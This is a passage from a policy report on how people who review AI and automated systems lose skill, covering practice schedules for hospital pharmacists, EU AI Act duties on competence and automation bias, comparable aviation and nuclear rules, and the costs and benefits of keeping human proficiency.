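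The 2022 review also found that beginners gained more from drill, while experienced people gained more from studying how a system works. Beginners who start with the theory may be overwhelmed. People who tutored others kept more of the skill themselves, so having a hospital's experienced pharmacists teach the new ones may help both groups.

### Proposals for users of AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues list measures that developers and employers could take to preserve the skills of people who use AI agents. Their position paper reports no experiments of its own. Other researchers have tested measures similar to some of these, but mostly for a different purpose or over a short period.

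| Proposal | Related tests | What remains a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Users record their own view before seeing the agent's | People relied less on wrong advice in short experiments | Using it to preserve skill |
| Users choose whether and when to see the agent's output | People who had to ask for advice accepted fewer wrong answers | Using it to preserve skill |
| Users regularly do the task without AI | Practice preserved students' skill at starting a simulated plant for weeks | The amount of practice, and its effect on users of agents |
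| Users rotate between work with and without AI | Ten minutes of manual control improved monitoring in a flight simulation | Rotation as a way to preserve skill |
| Employers plant errors and retrain users who miss them | Airport screeners' scores on planted weapons predicted their results in covert tests | Retraining in response to misses |
| Employers track whether users ask for more information when the stakes rise | None in the paper, which presents this as a new idea | The whole proposal |

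Agents make some of these measures harder to apply. A programmer can't record her own version of a 50-step task without doing most of the work herself. She could instead write down which files she expects the agent to change and what could go wrong, then compare her notes with the agent's plan.

The agent could also give the reviewer part of the problem without revealing its own answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some support for this. Seeing a model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but did not significantly raise it on questions the model had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered separate parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

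Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking users' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. A programmer who expects this may open extra files just to look thorough.

### A schedule for ten pharmacists

Suppose a hospital has ten pharmacists, who each work 160 hours in four weeks. In addition to planting one seeded error a day, it could begin with this schedule:

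| Practice for each pharmacist | Amount in four weeks | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the first 12 prescriptions each morning before seeing the software's answer | 240 prescriptions | 2 hours |
| Half a day without the software, which checks her work before release | 100 prescriptions | 1 hour |
| An hour of archived cases every fortnight, with immediate feedback | 40 cases, half of them dangerous | 2 hours |

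If deciding first adds half a minute per prescription, and checking without the software takes three minutes instead of 2.4, the whole team spends 50 extra hours every four weeks. This is about 3 per cent of its working time, or just under a third of a full-time post.

Every 12 weeks, the hospital calculates the share of dangerous archived cases the pharmacists caught, the share of harmless ones they queried, and the share of seeded errors they caught in ordinary work. It draws the archived cases at random from a large collection and never shows a pharmacist the same case twice, so that memory does not inflate the scores.

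The team sees 600 dangerous archived cases in 12 weeks. If it normally catches 80 per cent, chance alone would rarely produce a fall of five percentage points or more. The hospital could therefore adopt the following rule:

- If the team's score falls at least five points below its score in the first 12 weeks, double the time spent on archived cases for the next 12 weeks.
- If the score stays above that level for a year, drop the unaided half-day for five of the pharmacists and see whether their scores fall relative to the others'. Keep the archived cases, because they provide the measurement.
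- If one pharmacist's score falls by 15 points or more, test her on another 60 dangerous cases, mixed with as many harmless ones, before deciding that she needs retraining. In a team of ten, chance will produce at least one such fall in nearly one 12-week period out of five.

The hospital should always compare the team's results with those from its first 12 weeks, not the previous 12. Otherwise, the team could lose three points at each comparison without ever triggering the rule.

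The other two measures help the hospital choose the right remedy. If a pharmacist still does well on archived cases but misses more seeded errors, she has kept her skill but is not using it, so the hospital should look at her workload and attention before adding more practice. If she catches more dangerous cases but also queries many more harmless ones, she may simply have become more cautious.

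## Legal duties of competence, training and awareness of automation bias

A hospital that adopted this schedule would do more to keep its pharmacists in practice than the EU's AI Act expressly requires. The law can require a reviewer to be competent when appointed, to receive training, to be aware of automation bias, and to stay in practice. Only the last of these duties deals directly with skill decay. A pharmacist can hold a licence, complete a course on the software and know about automation bias, yet pass a dangerous dose because she has not judged a dose by herself for three years.

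In the AI Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it. The table shows who has each duty under five sets of rules.

| Rules | Competence | Training | Awareness of automation bias | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployer | Deployer | Provider | No express duty |
| UK data protection law | Guidance only | Guidance only | Guidance only | None |
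| Canada's directive on automated decisions | No separate duty | Government department | No separate duty | Repeat courses at the highest level |
| US airline rules | Pilot and airline | Airline | No separate duty | Pilot and airline |
| US nuclear rules | Operator and plant | Plant | No separate duty | Operator and plant |

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. These include many systems used in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit, and safety-related AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification, so a company cannot avoid it just by adding a reviewer.

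Article 14 is mainly about design. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. This clause requires the provider to supply a system that makes awareness possible, but does not order reviewers to be aware.

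Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). It does not specify an exam, a number of training hours or a date for retesting. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person could recognise an error.

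A regulator could still interpret Article 26(2) as including a duty to stay in practice. The article requires reviewers who *have* the necessary competence, and a pharmacist who has lost her skill no longer meets that requirement, even if she met it when the hospital appointed her. This reading is reasonable, but a hospital could not tell from the text how much practice is enough or how to prove it.

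The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. Separate verification is better than just putting a second person in the room, which did not reduce automation bias in experiments. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider two checks disproportionate.

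### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The stated reasons were the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

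Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a Q&A on the article's original version, describes a duty to take measures to ensure that staff are sufficiently AI literate. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have shifted this duty from companies to the Commission and member states. The final law kept it on companies but weakened it. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

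The change makes compliance easier to show but weaker evidence that staff are competent. A company could point to a course it offered, even if its staff learnt little from it. Deployers of high-risk systems will still need reviewers with the necessary competence, because the weaker Article 4 leaves Article 26(2) in place.

Some deployers will be exempt from that duty for years. The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, and new copies of an unchanged model are also exempt. If prescription software counts as high-risk under Annex I and its maker first sold it in 2027, a private hospital could buy an unchanged copy in 2030 without having to comply with Article 26(2). Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

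This exemption is badly matched to the problem of eroding oversight, because reviewers have the most time to relax their checks and lose their skills when a system has worked unchanged for years. A change to the design ends the exemption, but the reviewers may have needed the protection before then.

The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery to a separate set of product rules. The Commission must add the relevant design requirements, including those on human oversight, to those rules by August 2028. Article 26 is not among the provisions it must carry over, so this transfer does not require employers to assign competent reviewers. Other workplace laws may still require employers to train people who use dangerous machines.

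### Whether a regulator could enforce awareness

Product laws don't usually require a state of mind such as awareness. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Courts establish states of mind in other cases, such as when they decide whether a defendant intended a crime, but Laux and Ruschemeier identify several obstacles to establishing awareness of automation bias under Article 14.

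A single mistake is weak evidence of automation bias, because a recruiter who accepts a bad recommendation may have relied on it too readily or may have examined the application carefully and made the same mistake independently. Showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting the process as an experiment would probably be too slow and expensive, and expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the conditions in which people worked. An expert could examine what the provider told reviewers about the bias, or look for signs of inattention in the timing of their decisions.

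Such an expert needs records that go back far enough to show how the reviewer's work has changed. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months of logs might show that a pharmacist approves each prescription in 20 seconds, but could not show that she took two minutes when the software arrived three years earlier.

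For work with known right answers, a test may be cheaper than Laux and Ruschemeier suggest. Suppose a hospital gives a pharmacist 200 dangerous archived prescriptions, mixed with 200 harmless ones. For half of the dangerous ones she sees the software's mistaken approval, and for the other half she sees no recommendation. If she catches 80 of 100 without the approval and 60 of 100 with it, the standard error of the difference is

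√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.063

The gap of 20 percentage points is more than three times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 2.4 minutes per prescription, the test takes two working days. The result would show that wrong approvals influence this pharmacist, but not that one influenced her in the case before the court.

Other tasks have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss hiring software whose provider treats the selection of women as fair if their rate is at least 80 per cent of the men's. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 per cent, which is unfair by the provider's measure. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, and a reviewer might reasonably accept the result. She also has to apply EU discrimination law, which relies less on such thresholds. If nobody can establish what the unbiased decision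 would have been, it is hard to show that automation bias led her to a different one.

Enforcement could also make reviewers too distrustful of the system. A provider that fears a fine for automation bias might display so many warnings about its own system that reviewers reject good recommendations. Those errors would harm the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore criticise the Act for naming only automation bias and not the opposite tendency to trust an algorithm too little.

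The duty also does not cover some systems that could cause automation bias. Article 6(3) excludes certain Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, such as some that look for patterns in past decisions and are not meant to influence those decisions without proper human review. The provider makes this assessment itself. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system meant only to support them, and that Article 14 gives no protection once the provider has classified the system as not high-risk.

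### A warning label or a better design

The evidence suggests that a duty would do little to reduce automation bias if a provider could meet it by adding a warning. In experiments, people who knew an automated aid was fallible still missed many of its errors. If a provider can satisfy Article 14 with a paragraph in the manual, the clause could even do harm, because an employer could blame a reviewer for a bias she had been warned about.

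Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read the clause this way. They argue that it requires more, because Article 14 demands effective oversight. On their reading, a provider has not complied if its measures don't make reviewers less prone to automation bias, and evidence of the bias can count against the provider.

The best defence of the awareness duty is that it does not leave the reviewer to overcome the bias alone. The provider controls the screen that shows her the software's answer before she has examined the patient's results, and the hospital controls her quota of 200 prescriptions. Although Article 14(4)(b) names only the provider's duty, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "necessary support" in Article 26(2) should include requiring deployers to address the causes they control.

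This defence depends on a generous reading of "awareness", because a lower quota might reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it. A regulator could instead rely on the general requirement of effective oversight, but then the awareness clause would add little beyond drawing attention to the problem. No court can have settled the question, since the duty does not yet apply.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose making the duty more specific through harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that companies can follow to show compliance. These standards would refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Following them could mean testing each oversight arrangement for bias or, more cheaply, completing a checklist of known causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. A checklist would be easier to enforce, but companies could complete it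 without finding out whether reviewers catch errors.

Official guidance is also incomplete. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal with the earlier question of which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that guidance on compliance is to follow. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guideline on Article 14.

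### Meaningful involvement in Britain and Canada

Data protection law takes another approach and treats a decision as automated if a person contributes too little to it. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it, even though a person at the lender formally decides. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet both AI Act duties and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

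Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test into legislation. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For significant decisions of this kind, the organisation must inform the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what counts.

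The Act also allows solely automated decisions more widely than before, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. This may reduce nominal oversight. The old restrictions gave companies a reason to have a person click "approve" so that they could call a decision human. Companies can now more often acknowledge that a decision is automated and provide the safeguards.

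The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already said in guidance written under the earlier law that reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it together with other relevant information. The guidance also recommends training reviewers to understand the system's limits and to treat its output with healthy scepticism. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated.

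The second half of that test is essential, because even a perfect reviewer rarely disagrees with very reliable software. In its audit materials, the regulator suggests "mystery shopping" as a better form of proof. This means seeding errors by giving reviewers misleading data that should lead them to disagree with the AI. But this is only a suggestion, and British data protection law sets no minimum amount of practice.

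Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal government departments, not private companies. A department first completes a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Training requirements rise with the level:

- Level I requires no training.
- Level II requires documentation on how the system is designed and works.
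- Level III adds training courses that staff must complete.
- Level IV requires recurring courses and a way to verify that staff have completed them.

The directive therefore recognises that one course may not be enough, which the AI Act does not state expressly. But a department demonstrates compliance through attendance records, so a civil servant could take the course on a benefits system every year and never decide a claim without the system's help.

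### Pilots and reactor operators

Aviation and nuclear regulators make practice a condition of doing the job:

| Who | Minimum recent practice | Regular checks |
|---|---|---|
| US airline pilot | Three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days | For captains, a proficiency check every 12 months, with another check or simulator training between them |
| European airline pilot | Three take-offs, approaches and landings in the past 90 days | An airline proficiency check every six months |
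| Operator of a US power reactor | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | An operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years |
| Reviewer under the EU AI Act | None stated | None stated |

Compliance with these rules is much easier to verify than awareness. An inspector can count a pilot's landings or an operator's shifts. A pilot who has made only two landings in 90 days may not fly passengers until he makes the missing landings, which he can do in a simulator. A reactor operator who has worked too few shifts must work at least 40 hours of shifts under supervision before returning to duty.

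The reactor minimum of seven 8-hour shifts a quarter is only 56 hours, or about 11 per cent of full-time work, so it mainly affects licence holders who have moved to other jobs, such as training or management. A full-time operator meets it easily, but may spend all those hours watching a stable plant. The minimum keeps her familiar with the control room, while the operating test checks whether she can handle a fault.

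The pilots' rule has a similar weakness. Three landings preserve some landing skill, but a pilot can comply while the autopilot flies nearly all of the route and the computer does all the navigation. Navigation was the skill that had suffered most among the experienced pilots Casner and colleagues tested. The regular checks cover more than landings, but how much more depends on the examiner.

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying when conditions are suitable, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published similar recommendations. Neither sets a binding number of hours. Since 2019, US rules have required airlines to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand when speed readings are unreliable, the situation that the crew of Air France flight 447 faced.

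In an opinion issued before the Act, the European Parliament warned that automation could make people "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier). The Parliament linked this loss of practice to automation bias and called for appropriate training. The final Act mentions the bias but not the lost practice.

A single minimum for unaided practice would be hard to write into the AI Act. Aviation regulators can count landings because all airline pilots land aircraft, but the Act covers recruiters, teachers, bank staff and doctors. A regulator of one profession could set a more useful rule. For example, it might require pharmacists to check a number of prescriptions without software each quarter and take an annual test on archived cases. Nobody has measured how many prescriptions are enough to preserve the skill, so the test would be a better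 way to decide who may review the software's output.

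## Whether human proficiency is worth its cost once automation performs better

Regulators who require pilots and reactor operators to stay in practice assume that these skills are worth preserving. This is easy to defend while people are still better than the machine at something important. Once the machine does better work, practice means accepting slower or worse work today to keep a skill that people may never need. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* says that a person and an AI system together are often more capable than before, while the person alone may be less capable. The dispute is about how much that possible loss of individual ability matters.

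### The case for letting a skill lapse

An employer who wants to stop paying for practice needs four things to be true. One is that the system does better than people in abnormal cases as well as normal ones, which an average error rate cannot show. Suppose a system gets 1 per cent of ordinary cases wrong and 30 per cent of unusual ones, while a person gets 3 and 10 per cent wrong. If one case in 100 is unusual, the system's overall error rate is about 1.3 per cent and the person's about 3.1. The system would do better in any ordinary trial, although the person makes a third as many errors in the unusual cases. But people who defend human backup sometimes compare the machine with an ideal expert instead of real ones, such as the pilots Casner and colleagues studied, nearly all of whom came close to a stall when their speed readings failed.

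The employer also has to believe that a human backup adds little or makes results worse. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was stronger. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. These results fit Bainbridge's "impossible task", but they concern people who work alongside a system, not people who replace it when it is unavailable. A hospital could be right to stop its doctors from overruling the software and still want them to be able to work without it.

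Practice takes time, and if doctors practise on real patients, some patients get worse care than the automation would have given them. The benefit goes to other patients at some unknown later date. The employer may also lose the benefit, because workers can take their skill to another job. In the economic model of *Managing the Human Fallback*, this mobility can discourage a firm from keeping its workers in practice, but it can also encourage the firm to do so if workers prefer employers who let them build skill.

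Finally, giving up human proficiency makes sense only if the money saved buys more safety elsewhere, for instance through a second automated system. If two systems are each down 1 per cent of the time and fail independently, both are down at once for less than an hour a year on average. Keeping people proficient just to cover so little downtime would hardly ever be worth the cost.

This last premise depends on errors being independent. If two programs each get 1 per cent of cases wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case in 10,000. If they share a tenth of their errors, that rises to about 11 in 10,000. Programs from different companies may well be trained on the same data or run in the same data centre, which can lead them to fail on the same cases. People can also make the same mistakes as the AI, as those in the study by Berger and colleagues often did. An employer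 should measure how much a second program's errors and a person's errors each overlap with the first program's before deciding which to pay for.

### The case for keeping it

The most familiar reason to preserve a skill is that automated systems sometimes fail. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports the concern that doctors who have lost skills will be unprepared in a crisis. How serious this is depends on how long each outage lasts as well as on total downtime. Downtime of 1 per cent could mean a quarter of an hour every day, which is short enough for most work to wait, or three and a half days once a year, which is too long for much of it.

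A fault in an update may be less obvious than an outage, and it affects every copy of the program at once. A patient can often get a second opinion from a doctor who doesn't share the first doctor's error, but another copy of the same program would make the same mistake. A program can also become less accurate without being changed, as when a hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ slightly from those the program was trained on.

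Someone has to notice when an automated system gets worse, but this does not always require the skill that the system replaced. Cancers that a screening programme misses eventually cause symptoms, so a statistician who has never read a mammogram could detect the decline, although perhaps two years late. When hiring software rejects a good applicant, no comparable evidence of the mistake appears later. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* recommends retesting an automated checker on new cases whose right answers someone has established independently, but in many fields only an expert who still has the skill can establish those answers.

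An employer that waits until the need arises to retrain people must have a reserve of skill to use until the training takes effect. In the paper's example, an organisation loses a tenth of its skill in each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The organisation has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times the skill it needs, to have enough for the decisions it must make in the meantime. The reserve can be smaller if people regain skill by working manually during the outage.

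The paper also models an organisation that pays for all the harm from its errors, foresees the loss of skill, and chooses the cheapest policy. With a better automated checker, it keeps less practice:

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
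| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the worst. By that standard it was right to stop practising. But during failures it misses 41.3 per cent, while the organisation with the worst checker misses 23.0 per cent. If a regulator required it to catch at least half of all errors even during failures, its costs would rise by about 15 per cent. The model's parameters are invented, so these results show only that a sensible employer can let its reserve of human skill decline, not how often this happens.

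Employers who bear only part of the harm from errors have a less justifiable reason to cut practice. In the same model, an organisation that uses the intermediate checker and bears only 30 per cent of the harm catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent for one that bears all of it.

Out-of-practice reviewers can partly make up for lost skill by being more cautious, provided that somebody has time to deal with the extra queries. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alarms in 20 per cent of harmless cases instead of 5 per cent, it catches 50.6 per cent of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5 per cent.

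### A worked example from cancer screening

Suppose radiologists miss 5 per cent of cancers when they read scans alone and 3 per cent when they use software. If they always use the software, they fall out of practice and would miss 10 per cent without it. The hospital could prevent this by having them read a tenth of their cases unaided.

Out of every 1,000 cancers, 100 would then be among the unaided cases. The radiologists would miss five of these instead of three, so practice causes two extra misses. If the software is down 1 per cent of the time, ten of the 1,000 cancers would be read during outages. Practised readers would miss 0.5 of these on average and unpractised readers would miss one, so practice prevents half a miss, a quarter of the number it causes.

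If f is the share of cases that readers do unaided for practice, practice pays on outages alone when downtime exceeds

u = f × (5% − 3%) / (10% − 5%)

With f at 10 per cent, the threshold is 4 per cent, or about 15 days a year. It would fall to 1 per cent if reading a fortieth of cases unaided were enough to preserve the skill, but nobody knows whether it would be.

| Arrangement, with 1% downtime | Extra misses from practice | Misses prevented | Net effect per 1,000 cancers |
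|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of cases unaided | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 more missed |
| A fortieth of cases unaided | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Practice on archived cases only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 fewer missed |
| A tenth unaided, and practice also helps readers catch the software's errors | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 fewer missed |

Practising on archived cases does not harm patients, so the only cost is the readers' time. Suppose a programme screens 200,000 women a year, and five in every 1,000, or 1,000 in total, have cancer. Its 20 readers each spend two hours a month on archived cases, at $150 an hour. This costs $72,000 a year and prevents half a missed cancer a year, or $144,000 for each extra cancer found. The programme might find more cancers by spending that money on reaching women who don't attend. It could also hold the images from an outage until the software is running again, and then the readers' retained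 skill would not prevent any missed cancers.

The last row of the table changes the argument most. Suppose the software alone misses 40 cancers in 1,000 and practised readers find ten of them, leaving the 3 per cent missed in the example. If unpractised readers would find only eight, practice prevents almost two further misses per 1,000 cancers while the software is on, which is enough to make the practice worthwhile.

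The decision can therefore depend on two cancers in 1,000, a difference too small for an ordinary trial to detect. Researchers would need about 118,000 cancers in each group, and so more than 20 million women, to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 3.0 per cent from one of 3.2 per cent. They could far more easily test practised and unpractised readers on archived cancers that the software had missed, because distinguishing success rates of 25 and 20 per cent takes about 1,100 readings in each group.

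### The sextant at the US Naval Academy

For more than a century, students at the US Naval Academy learnt celestial navigation, or finding a ship's position from the stars. According to Military Times (2015), the academy cut the course in 1998, and the Navy ended all such training in the fleet in 2006. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, dates the subject's removal from the academy to 2006, perhaps because some lessons continued after the course ended. The Navy had a good reason to drop it, since GPS gives a position to within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant may get within 1.5 miles after laborious calculations.

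Training resumed for ship navigators in 2011 and at the academy in 2015. Fear of cyberattacks was one motive, though Arneson points out that electrical faults and satellite malfunctions are more likely causes of failure. An academy instructor told Military Times that the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup."

The evidence that the Navy should never have let the skill lapse is weak. Nobody had shut GPS off in the meantime, and neither account mentions a ship that got into trouble because it lacked a sextant. The instructor had studied the stars for two weeks in 2004 before navigating a cruiser, and he never needed what he had learnt.

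The academy did not restore the old standard either. Its new lessons take three hours, which Military Times reports is too little to make students skilled with a sextant, though some also get practice at sea. The lessons make more sense as a way to keep the subject familiar while a smaller number of ship navigators learn it properly, since they cannot turn every officer into a working backup.

Rebuilding was easier because other people had kept the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and one of its instructors shared his materials. A private foundation had also kept in touch with more than 500 navigators who could teach the subject in an emergency, but it disbanded in 2002 as its members died. If every school had stopped teaching the skill, as the Naval Academy did in 1998, the Navy might have had to relearn it from books.

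A second method of navigation is also useful while the first one still works. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes research showing that an adversary can jam or manipulate GPS and electronic charts. A navigator who checks the stars could notice that her GPS position is ten miles off. She could not detect an error of half a mile this way, and that is enough to put a ship on the rocks, so near the coast she needs landmarks and a paper chart.

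### Skills that few people miss, and the dispute in medicine

The economist David Autor (2024) lists farriery, typesetting, fur-trapping and spell-checking among the skills that once paid well and are now outdated or automated. He is writing about the labour market, not safety, but spell-checking suggests why losing some skills is acceptable. If the software fails, a writer can look the word up, and a spelling mistake rarely hurts anyone.

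*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that society may accept losing the ability to drive, but not the ability to do science. If an AI system reports a surprising discovery, people need practical knowledge of research to judge whether to believe it. The paper compares this knowledge to arithmetic, which schools kept teaching after calculators arrived. The need to judge discoveries is a good reason to keep some scientists skilled in each field, but it does not require every scientist to master every technique.

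Doctors disagree about which of their skills are worth keeping. Health Education England's *The risk of deskilling*, guidance from a training body for the National Health Service, warns that experts who come to depend on AI may fail to maintain their own judgement. It tells those who deploy AI to consider this risk and take steps to safeguard skills. A physician writing for EBSCO, which sells medical reference tools, replies that some of the old skills were never very good. Physical examination is notoriously bad at showing how well the heart's main chamber pumps, and it misses many cases of fluid in the abdomen. If ultrasound does these jobs better, little is lost when doctors forget the old method. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* adds that AI can take over documentation, billing and scheduling, which few doctors would want to practise for their own sake.

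Colonoscopy is harder to settle because the benefits of AI and the possible loss of skill are both large. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the disease, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by a relative 20 per cent and cut the share of adenomas that doctors missed by 55 per cent. If a clinic started at the Polish centres' original rate of 28.4 per cent and got the same relative gain, its detection rate with AI would be about 34 per cent. If its rate without AI fell to 22.4 per cent, as it did in the Polish centres, the clinic would have to work without AI almost half the time before its overall rate dropped below the original level.

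That calculation strongly favours AI, even if doctors do lose skill. But at the Polish centres, detection was lower even with AI than it had been before AI was introduced. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a pragmatic randomised trial in which this kind of software did not improve detection. A clinic that benefits little from the software has much more reason to worry about lost skill, so clinics need their own results before they can apply either average.

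### Whether a skill has worth apart from its results

Some philosophers object to treating skill only as insurance against machine failure. Avigail Ferdman argues that living well involves developing and exercising human capacities, and that some AI environments are hostile to this because they give people too few chances to practise. On this view, people can lose something valuable even if the machine never fails.

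The satisfaction of using a skill seems to be a good reason to keep practising it in many activities, even when machines perform better. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. But the satisfaction a doctor gets from finding a growth unaided does not justify a higher risk that she will miss one in a patient. It could justify giving her time to work on archived cases, or arranging her job so that she still exercises judgement elsewhere.

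*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes a way to choose which skills to preserve. It argues that people should keep the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy, such as making informed decisions about their lives and taking part in democracy, but can hand vacuuming to a robot. It also includes capacities that it says AI cannot simulate, such as moral cognition. If that is right, no machine performs them better, so they fall outside the present question. The autonomy argument is more relevant, since a person might have reason to choose her own career even if a program would choose better, but it gives little support for preserving the ability to read mammograms.

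Shannon Vallor thinks people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and good character. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she warns that automated weapons could lead to "moral deskilling" among soldiers, even if a person supervises the weapon and can intervene. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she extends the concern to social robots and new media, but allows that technology could also strengthen moral skills. Her argument is partly about results, since a soldier who has never had to decide whether an attack is justified may be no use as a safeguard, even one who knows the controls well.

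*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests, more hopefully, that people who lose technical skills might gain skill in judgement and virtue instead. This could happen where the technical and moral parts of a decision can be separated. For example, a doctor can discuss whether an operation is worth its risks without being able to find the tumour herself. But if her task is to say whether the software has missed a tumour, she needs to be able to read the scan, however wise she is.

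### When each side is right

Proficiency has little value as a backup if nobody can take over in time, as with the reactor faults that Bainbridge would leave to automatic protection. If people do have time, its value depends on whether the work can stop safely. A screening programme can wait a few days to read its images, and a company can pause an AI agent before it makes a payment. Such employers can let a skill lapse with much less risk, provided that someone notices the failure and the employer has tested that the work can be stopped. An emergency department that is receiving patients cannot stop, so it needs either people who can continue without the system or a second system that does not share the first one's faults.

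The number of people who must stay proficient depends on their job. Everyone who is supposed to catch the system's errors needs the skill, because an unskilled reviewer provides only nominal oversight. If the job is only to cover outages, a small group may be enough. Suppose ten equally busy hospitals use screening software that is down 1 per cent of the time at each, but never at two of them at once. Readers at one hospital practise without the software on a tenth of their cases, and swap cases with whichever hospital has lost its software. This practice covers only 1 per cent of all cases, so it causes 0.2 extra misses per 1,000 cancers and still prevents 0.5.

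If a faulty update disables the software at all ten hospitals at once, the same readers can cover only a tenth of the work and prevent 0.05 misses, a quarter as many as their practice causes. Hospitals that use the same software therefore can't rely on each other's readers, and any of them that can't postpone urgent cases needs some proficient readers of its own.
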